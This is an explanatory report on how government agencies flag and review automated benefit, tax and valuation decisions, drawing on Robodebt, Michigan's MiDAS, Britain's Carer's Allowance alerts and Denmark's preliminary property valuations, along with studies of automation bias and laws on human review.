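Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior DHS official had intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff while the proposal was being drafted. It also found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, in 2017. It cleared four other people of corruption.

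The Ombudsman, who had been misled, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The quoted qualification hides the problem, because the software could calculate correctly and still have no information about the fortnights that mattered.

Individual appeals could have exposed the fault. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS obtained better evidence in those cases, as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department used other evidence to recalculate it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on the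 method. A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended that November when the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

### Refunds, compensation and the law in 2026

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off $1.751 billion in debts, according to the royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimated that about 433,000 people had received such debts.

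A class action settlement then distributed about $112 million in 2022 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). The royal commission's evidence reopened the case, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved a further $475 million. The judgment's headnote describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration" (Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026)). About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, and the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected gross savings of $1.1 billion from the first three years of tax records.

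Parliament also had to stop the compensation from reducing people's current benefits. An act that received royal assent in September 2026 exempts the payments from social security income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site.

Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain explanations of how each system works, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* describes a public consultation that drew more than 40 submissions. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal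 agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government announced in July 2026 that it would develop the framework.

Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require risk assessments, explanations to the people affected and a human override for high-risk systems, and would let the Ombudsman audit them. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as still before parliament. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty requires privacy policies to include key details about automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

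Parliament's existing scrutiny concentrates on discretion. Senate committees examine whether a proposed law would let software make decisions that call for judgement, according to guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts the government's bills. This scrutiny would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt, because averaging is a fixed rule that involves no judgement. Chaney's requirement to explain decisions comes closer to addressing the fault. If a notice had shown $600 of income in a fortnight when the student had no job, the student would at least have known what to dispute.

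### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency treated a mismatch as grounds to accuse people of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided many of these cases with no person involved. WKAR (2017) reported that the consequences included penalties, wage deductions and lost tax refunds, and that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017.

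The first signs of trouble came from appeals. A state auditor's review in February 2016 found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this result could overstate the error rate among everyone else. But the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, which kept some with strong cases from appealing in time.

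The state then looked at cases itself. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The agency first re-examined 22,427 and found that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. A fuller review, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes, covered 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people had not appealed:

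| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The state began refunding more than $20.8 million. The investigators' findings were wrong 44 percent of the time, about half the computer's error rate. This suggests that human review helped, although the cases were not assigned at random, and those that reached an investigator may have involved stronger evidence from the start. The error rate was still too high for the process to be safe, even with a person involved.

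In most of the reversed cases, the fraud finding was wrong because people had not intended to cheat, but they had still received money they were not entitled to. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 5 percent of the reversals involved no overpayment. A mismatch was therefore very poor evidence of intent. It may have been fairly good evidence of an overpayment, although the agency was judging its own earlier work.

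In other cases the comparison had failed, for much the same reason as in Australia. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people had earned the money outside the weeks for which they claimed benefits. Someone who works for the first eight weeks of a quarter and is unemployed for the last five will have both wages and benefits in that quarter without doing anything wrong.

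The 85 percent reversal rate shows how much a flag can differ from a finding. If the other 15 percent of the computer's accusations were justified, its precision was well above the 7 percent at which a review paid for itself in the earlier cost example. Its output could therefore have been worth using to choose cases to investigate, even though treating each accusation as proof of fraud was wrong more than five times out of six.

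Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that Michigan had ended the automatic findings and now required staff to review every fraud accusation. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

### The case for pursuing more discrepancies

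Both agencies faced a large backlog of unreviewed matches. In November 2014 a DHS manager wrote that the comparison had produced matches for 260,000 people in the 2013–14 financial year, while the department had the staff to review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases. It also had 866,857 unexamined matches from 2010–11 to 2012–13, which would have taken about 29 years to review at 30,000 a year.

Some of those people had received too much, as the royal commission accepted. Michigan's review left about 18,700 fraud findings in place and found that other overpayments were honest mistakes. If an agency never looks at smaller discrepancies, people who hide modest amounts of income keep money that others with the same income do not get. Automation also seemed to place little burden on honest recipients, who would be able to correct the record online. DHS legal staff thought the existing review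 and appeal process dealt adequately with the risk of inaccurate debts.

That last argument holds only if people receive the letter, understand it and can prove their income. DHS had good reason to doubt this before the full launch, because the contact rate in the pilots was 40 percent.

The $1.1 billion savings forecast was also doubtful. It worked out to about $1,270 for each of the 866,857 matches. But staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files from each year, chosen for their large discrepancies, and the royal commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining cases were likely to be worth less, just as the smallest deviations in the earlier cost example were not worth reviewing.

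Even on the department's own figures, the forecast did not justify dropping the evidence. If the average match was worth $1,270, hiring people to obtain payroll records would have paid for itself as long as each case cost less than that. If the average was much lower, many of the cases were not worth pursuing by any method. Hiring and training reviewers takes time, so the department could not have cleared the backlog at once. But Robodebt's online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency staff anyway to handle enquiries.

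### From a flag to a decision

An agency can use a discrepancy to choose which cases to review, but it needs evidence for the period in question before it decides a case. If the law sets a benefit by the fortnight, the agency needs records such as payslips, bank statements or the employer's payroll, because an annual total cannot show how much someone was entitled to in a given fortnight. The agency is usually better placed than the recipient to get the payroll record, because it may have a legal power to demand it, as DHS did, and a person who left a job on bad terms may not want to ask for it.

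The person also needs a chance to answer before the decision takes effect. They need to receive a notice that sets out the dates, amounts and calculation, with enough time to respond and some way to reply other than a website. Otherwise the agency may act on a fault that the person could have quickly explained, as happened in 2025 when the British tax authority stopped some families' Child Benefit because of incomplete travel records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people have "ample and appropriate opportunities" to challenge a proposed debt before recovery begins, and that recovery stop while a debt is in dispute unless the law expressly allows it to continue.

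The burden of proof has to stay with the agency throughout. If someone doesn't reply, the agency still knows only that two records don't match, so it should ask the employer or close the case. Under this rule, some people who were overpaid will keep the money when the employer has gone and no record survives. An agency can make this less common by checking each year's discrepancies promptly, while people still have their payslips, rather than five years later.

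One request to each employer would settle all three cases in the example. The payroll record shows that the student earned nothing while claiming, so the agency drops the matter. It shows that the second person earned $1,200 a fortnight while reporting no income, so the agency can claim back $5,200, which is $1,300 more than averaging would have produced. The third person's steady pay confirms the $3,900 debt. The agency would still need evidence that either of the last two meant to deceive it before calling that person a fraud.

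## What happens after a case is flagged

Payroll records can settle a flagged case only if someone checks them. Britain's Carer's Allowance had reviewers and received payroll data three times a day, but many carers still built up debts for months or years because nobody opened their cases.

### The Carer's Allowance alerts

Carer's Allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2024-25 it paid £81.90 a week, and a carer could earn up to £151 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole £81.90 for that week.

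DWP began using the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service for this benefit in autumn 2018. The service takes the pay data that employers send to the tax authority and generates an alert when a carer's pay exceeds the limit. The payroll data are a corroborating record, and the earnings limit is the threshold. An alert doesn't prove an overpayment, because the carer may have expenses that bring the pay back under the limit. The National Audit Office's *Carer’s Allowance* (2024), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, shows what became of the alerts in 2022-23:

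| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts the department received | about 1.9 million |
| Alerts it prioritised after checking net pay | about 386,000 |
| Cases, after grouping each carer's alerts | 107,500 |
| Cases staff investigated | 50,000 |
| Investigations that found or prevented an overpayment | 12,600 |

Staff investigated 47 percent of the cases, and 25 percent of those investigations found or prevented an overpayment. The 25 percent understates how often the alerts were right, because staff also closed cases in which the department had already acted on other information. Staff investigated only 9 percent of cases in the service's first year, and no more than 52 percent in any year up to 2023-24.

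A simple formula determined which alerts staff saw first. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that the formula used only the type of alert and how often the carer was paid, not how far their pay was above the limit. The system deleted an alert after 187 days if nobody had worked on it, but a new alert for the same person restarted the count. A carer who earned too much every month could therefore stay in the queue indefinitely, and Sayce heard of one alert that had waited more than five years.

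When a caseworker did open an alert, they checked the carer's earnings as far back as 2019. A carer who earned £5 a week over the limit throughout 2023-24 would have gained £260 in pay and had to repay £3,991 in benefit. That year the department found 339 new overpayments of more than £10,000, although the average was £988, down from £1,471 four years earlier.

At the end of 2023-24, 136,730 people owed £251.7 million in Carer's Allowance overpayments from all causes. In February 2025, the department told Parliament that 86,900 people had debts from excess earnings. Sayce also reports that between 2019 and 2024 the department detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five carers who combined the benefit with paid work.

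Some press coverage compared the affair to the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers. Sayce rejected the comparison because she found no evidence that the payroll data were wrong.

### Why staff investigated only half

The department had justified the service to the Treasury as a way to save money. In July 2024, government auditors found that the department set staffing levels to meet a savings target, which it could do by investigating about half of the alerts. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that "we were only funded for 50%", according to the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Both explanations can be true, because the department had written the business case that asked for that level of funding.

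But the department's figures suggest that it stopped too early. In 2022-23 the investigations cost £2.17 million, or about £43 per case, and saved an estimated £33 million, or £660 per case. At the same cost per case, investigating the other 57,400 cases would have cost about £2.5 million. Under the cost rule, that would have been worthwhile if those cases saved, on average, at least about a fifteenth as much as the ones staff had chosen.

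Later results give no sign that the remaining cases were so poor. In 2024-25, staff processed 76 percent of alerts, and 29 percent of investigations found or prevented an overpayment. The share of investigations that did so was 25 and 30 percent in the previous two years. If the formula had put the best cases first, that share should have fallen as staff worked further down the list. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2024-25 figures are unaudited and the overpayments may have been smaller.

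The savings target also left out much of the loss that a quick review prevents, because it covered money for the Treasury but not the harm to a carer who has to repay thousands of pounds. Sayce concluded that other parts of the department might have argued for more staff if they had examined the business case from the carer's side.

Besides payroll alerts, the department has underused its own records of the benefits it pays to each person. It overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 because it failed to take income from other benefits into account, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that staffing also contributed to an error in the tax authority's Child Benefit checks.

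### Examining every alert

The government's autumn 2024 budget paid for staff to review all new alerts and clear the old ones. By November 2025 they had cleared the backlog, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2025). Two months later, Schofield told MPs that staff now dealt with alerts "within a matter of days". If a carer's pay goes over the limit and the department stops the benefit within two weeks, the debt is at most about £170.

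A text message can be faster still. From July to September 2024 the department sent more than 3,500 texts to carers whose pay had triggered an alert. Nearly 2,000 replied, and the department identified about 2,500 overpayments. The pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of those carers would have reported the change anyway.

Schofield also told MPs that earnings-related overpayments had fallen from 2.1 percent in 2020 to 1.3 percent in the latest statistics. Those statistics predate the clearing of the backlog, so they don't measure the effect of full coverage. The National Audit Office is studying whether the department is now bringing the problem under control, and lists its report for publication in winter 2026/27.

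### Reviewers with the wrong rule

Opening more cases would not have helped every carer, because for ten years the reviewers had faulty instructions on averaging earnings. Suppose the limit is £196 a week and a carer earns £150 in three weeks of a month and £250 in the fourth. The carer loses £83.30 for the fourth week if each week is assessed separately, but owes nothing if earnings are averaged over the month, because the average is £175 a week.

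The law allowed officials to average earnings that fluctuated irregularly if this gave a more accurate picture. The department's guidance did not reflect that, and staff told Sayce that averaging virtually never happened. A prompt, conscientious reviewer could therefore open an alert, check the payslips and confirm a debt that the carer did not owe. About 17 percent of recipients have earnings, and two in five of those surveyed in 2024 worked hours that changed from week to week, according to DWP's *Government Response to the Independent Review* (2025).

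The department corrected the guidance in September 2025. On 13 April 2026 it began reassessing more than 200,000 cases going back to April 2015, and it expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026). An earlier estimate of 26,000 came from applying the new guidance to a sample of just under 1,000 cases and scaling up the share whose outcome changed, which would have been about 13 percent.

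The exercise has a budget of £75 million over three financial years. If all of that pays for the work itself, it is as much as £375 a case, almost nine times the cost of investigating an alert in 2022-23. Data protection rules required the department to delete old records, so some of the evidence no longer exists. Carers in those cases will have to apply through an online form, which the department aimed to open in late 2026. UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) records the minister Stephen Timms telling MPs in October 2026 that most people needed to take no action, but it gives no number of completed cases.

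Caseworkers also couldn't see a household's full position. Their computer system dates from 1997 and doesn't connect to the department's other systems, so they copied information between programs by hand. About 70 percent of people who receive Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit or another means-tested benefit. Universal Credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance, so if the department overpaid a carer on Universal Credit £1,000 of Carer's Allowance, it probably also underpaid them about £1,000 of Universal Credit.

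Different offices calculate the debt and the arrears. Sayce heard that six-month delays between the two calculations were common, and that some carers had repaid debts that the arrears should have cancelled. The department says automatic offsetting will not begin before 2027/28.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Even with the right rule and all the records, a reviewer may accept a wrong figure because a computer produced it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with 80 students who monitored gauges in a simplified flight task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation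 about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong automated suggestion, but it still makes them less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

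These percentages don't apply directly to benefit officers, who have more time than a student at a simulator and different evidence from a radiologist. But they do show that people often miss errors they have the means to spot. Automation bias may also help explain why 44 percent of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even after an investigator had looked at the automated accusation, although poor evidence or heavy workloads could have had the same effect.

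Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner.

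This gives an agency another reason not to set its threshold too low. In the earlier example of a million awards, about one flagged award in eight was wrong, which should keep reviewers more alert than they would be if they read awards at random. If the agency lowers the threshold until only one flagged award in a hundred is wrong, reviewers may miss more of the errors they are sent. The cost rule treats the share of errors that reviewers find as fixed, so it would overstate the benefit of the lower threshold.

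An agency can mix past cases with known errors into the flagged cases and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught the errors. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The agency can also use the planted cases to measure how many errors reviewers find.

The review screen should show the old value, the new value and the input that changed, because a reviewer who sees only the new value and an "approve" button has nothing to compare it with. For the Valparaiso house, the screen would have shown $121,900, $400 million and no change in the building. For a carer with irregular pay, it would list each week's earnings beside the average. Reviewers could also enter the figure they expect before seeing the computer's, but this takes longer and is practical only for the largest deviations.

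### Reviewers who cannot change the result

Sometimes a reviewer can see exactly what went wrong but cannot correct it. Universal Credit counts the wages a person receives in each monthly assessment period. Suppose an employee is paid on the last day of the month and the assessment period starts on the same day. If that day is a Sunday, the employer pays on the Friday before, which can put two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

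Suppose someone earns £800 a month and would receive £1,000 in Universal Credit if they earned nothing. The first £200 of earnings doesn't affect the award, and each further pound reduces it by 63 pence, the rate at the time.

| | Wages counted | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Normal month | £800 | £622 |
| Month with two paydays | £1,600 | £118 |
| Month with no payday | £0 | £1,000 |

The person receives £1,118 over the two unusual months instead of £1,244. They lose £126 because the £200 exemption goes unused in the month without wages, and they have to live on a much smaller award in the month before.

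A comparison with the previous award would flag the fall from £622 to £118 at once. A reviewer could explain the fall from the two pay dates alone. But the software had applied the regulations correctly, so staff had no power to move a payday to the month it belonged to.

Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers challenged this. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the department argued that an exception would be costly and would undermine the benefit's automated design. The Court of Appeal rejected the women's reading of the existing regulations, but held that the department's failure to solve the problem was irrational and therefore unlawful. New regulations in November 2020 let officials assign a monthly wage to a different assessment period. The flag could have identified these cases years earlier, but reviewers could not have fixed them until the law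 changed.

Australia's aged-care system limited reviewers by design. Under the Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, an assessor enters an older person's answers and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight classes, with yearly budgets from about $11,000 to $78,000. At launch, assessors could not override the class, even if they had visited the person and thought it plainly too low. The older person could ask for a formal review.

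The argument for banning overrides is consistency, which Arkansas officials also gave as their reason for replacing nurses' judgment. Two people with the same needs should get the same budget whoever assesses them. But a ban doesn't remove the assessor's judgment, because the assessor still chooses the answers. An assessor who can't correct a result they believe is wrong may be tempted to change the answers until the result looks right. The agency then loses both an accurate record of the person's needs and the evidence that its formula is faulty.

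Cook County's rule avoids both problems by letting analysts change a value for listed reasons and requiring a comment. An agency that records overrides this way can count them. If assessors raise the class for a fifth of people with dementia but hardly anyone else, the formula probably underrates dementia.

### What to pay during the review

While a reviewer works on a case, the agency has to decide what to pay or charge. Suppose a household has been getting £400 a month, the software produces a new award of £250, and the review takes two months. The agency could keep paying £400, switch to £250 or suspend payment.

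| Paid during the review | If £250 turns out to be right | If £400 turns out to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Old amount, £400 | Agency has overpaid £300 and may reclaim it | Nobody loses |
| New amount, £250 | Nobody loses | Household is £300 short until it gets arrears |
| Nothing | Household is £500 short until it gets arrears | Household is £800 short until it gets arrears |

Suspension is the worst choice for the household in both columns, because it withholds even the £250 that would be due under either figure. It makes sense mainly when the agency suspects that the claimant doesn't exist or that a thief is collecting the money. In other cases, the choice is between paying the old amount and paying the new one. Paying the old amount puts the immediate risk on the agency, which can absorb a £300 loss more easily than a household on £400 a month.

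With an increase, by contrast, the household has to wait for the extra money if the agency keeps paying the old amount. If the award rises from £250 to £400, the agency can pay £250 at once and the remaining £150 after a quick review. A billing office can similarly collect the customer's usual amount and delay collecting the disputed part.

In some programmes, US law protects a person's existing payments while they contest a decision to stop them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a hearing. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government,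 which are much the same quantities as those in the cost rule. Congress later let many disability recipients choose to keep their payments during an appeal.

Medicaid, which pays for the Arkansas care hours, has a similar rule. The state must normally send notice at least ten days before a cut. If the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, the state generally has to continue the services until the decision. A state that wins may reclaim the cost of the extra services, which may deter people who have a good case but can't be sure of winning. The rule also protects only people who act in time, whereas an agency that holds a flagged award also protects people who never open the letter.

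Paying the old amount during a review protects people only if the review is quick or the agency bears the cost of its own delay. With Carer's Allowance, the department kept paying carers while alerts waited in the queue, but later reclaimed years of payments. To avoid this, an agency could, for instance, give up its claim to anything it paid more than three months after a flag, unless the person had hidden the facts. That would cost public money, but it would also give managers a reason to have staff open the alerts.

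The department faced a similar choice about whether to collect old debts during the reassessment. In March 2026, a parliamentary committee complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that carers still faced repayment demands based on the discredited guidance. *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*, from the advice site Benefits and Work, reported 1,400 such demands in January alone. In an April debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Carer’s Allowance Overpayments Debate* (2026), the MP Rushanara Ali asked the minister for an assurance that these penalties would not continue.

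If about 13 percent of the cases change on reassessment, most of the debts will stand. This is the department's best argument for continuing to collect them. But the department can collect a valid debt later, while a carer who pays a false one may go without essentials until the refund arrives. Carers can ask the department to waive a debt, but it approved only 3 of the 18 requests it received in 2025/26, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026).

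### Legal duties of human review

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of review described here. It covers high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. People overseeing these systems must be able to monitor them, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies", and to disregard, override or reverse their output. They must also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to ensure they have the necessary competence, training and authority.

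The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and similar uses. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's averaging or the Universal Credit calculation in Johnson's case.

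British law covers fixed rules too, but it generally lets an agency decide first and review the decision only if the person objects. Under provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026, anyone subject to a significant decision made without "meaningful human involvement" has the right to receive information about it, make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. These provisions do little for carers, because a caseworker had usually made the decision.

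In the United States, an April 2025 White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI and to give people harmed by it timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many comparisons of records for federal benefit programmes, including some by states. An agency generally may not cut or stop a person's benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it. That would rule out treating a mismatch as a debt. But the statute restricts only what an agency does with a match, so leaving half its matches unopened for years would not break this rule.

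## How well the checks work in tax and benefits

An agency that has always run a check can't easily tell what would have happened without it. Denmark's property valuation agency and Britain's tax authority have some evidence, because each left out a check and restored it after a public outcry. The Danish check is for catching wrong valuations, and the British one is for clearing people wrongly flagged by another data source.

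### Denmark's model-only valuations

Danish homeowners pay one tax on the value of their whole property and another on the value of the land, so the valuation agency, Vurderingsstyrelsen, needs two figures for each home. The property value is the price the home would probably fetch. The land value is what the plot would be worth with nothing built on it, assuming the owner put it to the most profitable use that planning rules allow.

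A model calculates both figures from past sales and public registers. In an ordinary valuation, staff then examine cases with missing or inadequate data. In a small early batch of the 2020 valuations, staff changed the model's result in about 25 to 30 percent of cases, although many of the changes were minor. The results for this batch come from a government bill quoted in *Foreløbige ejendomsvurderinger af ejerboliger* (2024), a statement by Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand).

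A new property tax system was due to start in 2024, but the agency could not finish the valuations in time. If the government had used the old valuations in the meantime, some owners could have faced large extra bills once the new ones arrived. In June 2023 parliament therefore allowed the agency to publish preliminary valuations straight from the model. The agency could rely on register data even if the data were obviously wrong. It did not have to consult owners, and they could not appeal. The bill's argument for skipping the manual work was that staff could spend their time on the final valuations.

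On 12 September 2023 the agency published preliminary valuations of 1,801,000 homes and 78,000 properties that combine housing and business. For about 68,100 of the homes, or nearly 4 percent, the model had valued the land at more than the whole property. Later that month the tax ministry told politicians that in an ordinary valuation, the agency would have sent all such cases to staff before issuing a final figure. The agency therefore already treated a land value above the total property value as a warning sign in its normal procedure.

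Most of the worst errors came from faulty planning data, according to Vurderingsstyrelsen's *Efterfølgende kvalitetssikring af foreløbige 2022-vurderinger* (2024). Suppose a cottage on a large rural plot would sell for DKK 3 million, but the planning data wrongly show that the owner may divide the plot into ten building sites. The model might then value the land at DKK 9 million and the whole property at DKK 3 million. Comparing the two values exposes the fault because the planning error raises only the land value.

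This test compares two outputs and uses no past values. That was an advantage in Denmark, where, as in Norway, the government had introduced a new system to correct the old valuations. But it also makes the Danish results only indirect evidence about historical baselines. They concern the steps that follow any comparison, such as choosing a threshold and deciding which cases to review first.

### The screening in autumn 2023

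The agency had two months to correct the worst valuations before it loaded them into the advance tax statements for 2024 on 13 November. An automatic filter first cleared any home whose land value was below DKK 0.5 million or differed from the property value by less than DKK 3 million. Caseworkers then reviewed the remaining homes, starting with those that had the largest gaps and the highest land values. For each home, they checked whether the planning data matched the rules in force, whether the building register was right, and whether the model's valuation was based on too many building plots or left out limits such as nature protection lines.

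The agency chose this order to reach the owners with the most money at stake without delaying the final valuations. Many of them would not have paid more immediately anyway, because a tax discount protected them. Like other absolute limits, the DKK 3 million limit can miss errors that are large relative to a property's value. A home would pass if the model valued the whole property at DKK 1 million and its land alone at DKK 3.9 million, almost four times as much.

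Altogether the agency changed the preliminary valuations of 95,600 properties:

- Staff changed about 5,000 after examining them individually.
- Adjustments to the model changed 55,600.
- Another 35,000 received additions or deductions that the agency had already made in their ordinary 2020 valuations.

Individual review accounted for only about 5 percent of the changes, but it contributed to many of the others. When caseworkers found why a value was wrong, analysts looked for ways to correct the same fault in the model. One adjustment set the land value to zero if nothing remained of the plot after subtracting the road. Others improved how the model used planning codes and building types in rural areas. When an adjustment seemed possible, the agency delayed manual review of the affected homes until it had rerun the model, so that all homes with the same characteristics were treated the same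 way. Reviewers who record why a flagged value is wrong can therefore also help correct unflagged values with the same fault.

Before and after this work, the agency counted the homes whose land was valued above the whole property. The figures are rounded, so the groups don't add up exactly.

| Land value minus property value | Homes on 12 September | Homes on 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Up to DKK 3 million | 62,900 | 58,800 |
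| DKK 3 to 5 million | 3,100 | 700 |
| Over DKK 5 million | 2,200 | 500 |
| All | 68,100 | 59,900 |

About 5,300 homes had a gap of more than DKK 3 million. Vurderingsstyrelsen reports that it adjusted about 3,400 land values, or 64 percent of that number, after manually checking the properties with such gaps. In 96 percent of these adjustments, the gap fell below DKK 3 million. For about 8,200 of all 68,100 homes, or 12 percent, the agency changed the valuation enough that the land was no longer valued above the whole property.

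### Why 64 and 12 percent are not precision

The 64 percent for large gaps and the 12 percent for any gap are not comparable measures of precision, because they are based on different kinds of changes. The 3,400 includes any adjustment to the land value after a manual check, while the 8,200 includes only changes that removed the anomaly, whether staff or the model made them. If staff cut a land value from DKK 9 million to 4 million for a property worth DKK 3 million, the change would count towards the 3,400 but not the 8,200.

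Caseworkers also concentrated on the large gaps, and the filter had passed nearly all the small ones, so the 58,800 homes that still had a small gap in November may include many wrong values that nobody examined. Some of those homes had started with a larger gap. Depending on how many, between 7 and 13 percent of the homes that started with a small gap were no longer anomalous by November.

It is also hard to tell why a home with a large gap was left unadjusted. A caseworker may have found the value correct, the model may have corrected it first, or staff may have run out of time. Calculating precision requires knowing how many homes staff reviewed and what they concluded about each one.

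The land value can also correctly exceed the property value, particularly if a building combines a home with a business. The property value then covers only the home, while the land value covers the whole plot. In September, about 18,000 of the 78,000 mixed properties showed this anomaly. Adjustments to the model removed the anomaly from about 8,500 of them without manual work.

Finally, it isn't obvious when a valuation is wrong. The Danish government planned to accept a margin of 20 percent either way, because nobody can predict a sale price exactly. Of the roughly 85,400 land values the agency changed, about 34,800 moved by no more than 20 percent, so some of the old values may have been acceptable. But about 20,300 moved by more than half, well outside the margin.

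The evidence supports starting with the largest gaps, since those cases produced many corrections, but it doesn't show how much more often they were wrong than cases with smaller gaps. The agency could have measured this by having staff review a few hundred randomly chosen homes in each group.

The screening gives no estimate of recall either. The agency defined a "very skewed" valuation as one with a land value that was far too high, and it looked for these by checking whether the land value exceeded the property value. It found no obvious examples elsewhere, but acknowledged that there could be other errors. This check could not catch land values that were far too low.

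Sale prices can reveal some of the errors that the comparison misses, including those that affect both values. Sellers could ask for a correction if the price they expected differed from the preliminary valuation. By January 2024, the agency had handled 3,777 requests connected with purchases or sales and changed 1,619 valuations, or 43 percent, though the people who ask are not typical.

### The ombudsman's conclusion

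The ombudsman's investigation focused on how the agency had prepared and checked the model's results. It did not cover the lack of an appeal, because that was parliament's decision. The law allowed for preliminary valuations that were incomplete or inaccurate, but the ombudsman thought the agency still had to make them as accurate as it could within those limits.

Folketingets Ombudsmand concluded that, as part of sound IT planning, the agency should have done more to find and prevent very skewed valuations before publication. The special law and the difficulty of building a large public IT system did not change that conclusion. The ombudsman added that publishing such valuations was unlikely to support trust in the tax authorities.

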